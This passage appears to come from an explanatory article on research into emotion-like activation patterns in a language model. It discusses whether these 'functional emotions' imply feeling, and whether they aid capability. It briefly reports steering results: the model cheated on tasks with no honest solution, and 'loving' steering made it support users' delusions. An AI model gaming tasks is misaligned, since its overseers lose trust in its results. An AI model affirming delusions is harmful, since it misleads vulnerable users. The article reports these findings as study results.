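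The researchers found no lasting emotional state either. The patterns track the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. Because the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, it may recover a mood when needed without maintaining it continuously. BayesAct, by contrast, keeps an estimate of how people feel about one another and updates it after every event.

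Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of a person with an emotion. They say this doesn't imply any subjective experience. A novelist, for example, can represent a character's despair in detail, and use it to decide what the character does next, without feeling despair.

It is also unclear whether the vectors make the model more capable. They clearly affect its behavior, but the steering experiments measured preferences and misconduct, not skill at ordinary work. Adding "calm" reduced cheating on tasks that had no honest solution, which made the model more trustworthy but not a better programmer. Adding "loving" made the model more likely to support a user's delusions, and subtracting "loving" made it harsher, so no single setting was best for everything.

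A more direct test would be to remove all 171 patterns and check what the model could no longer do. It might still write good software but become worse at predicting how a patient would react to bad news. That would mean this model relies on the patterns to understand people. A system with different training might store the same knowledge in another form, such as an explicit record of what each patient fears and how they reacted before.
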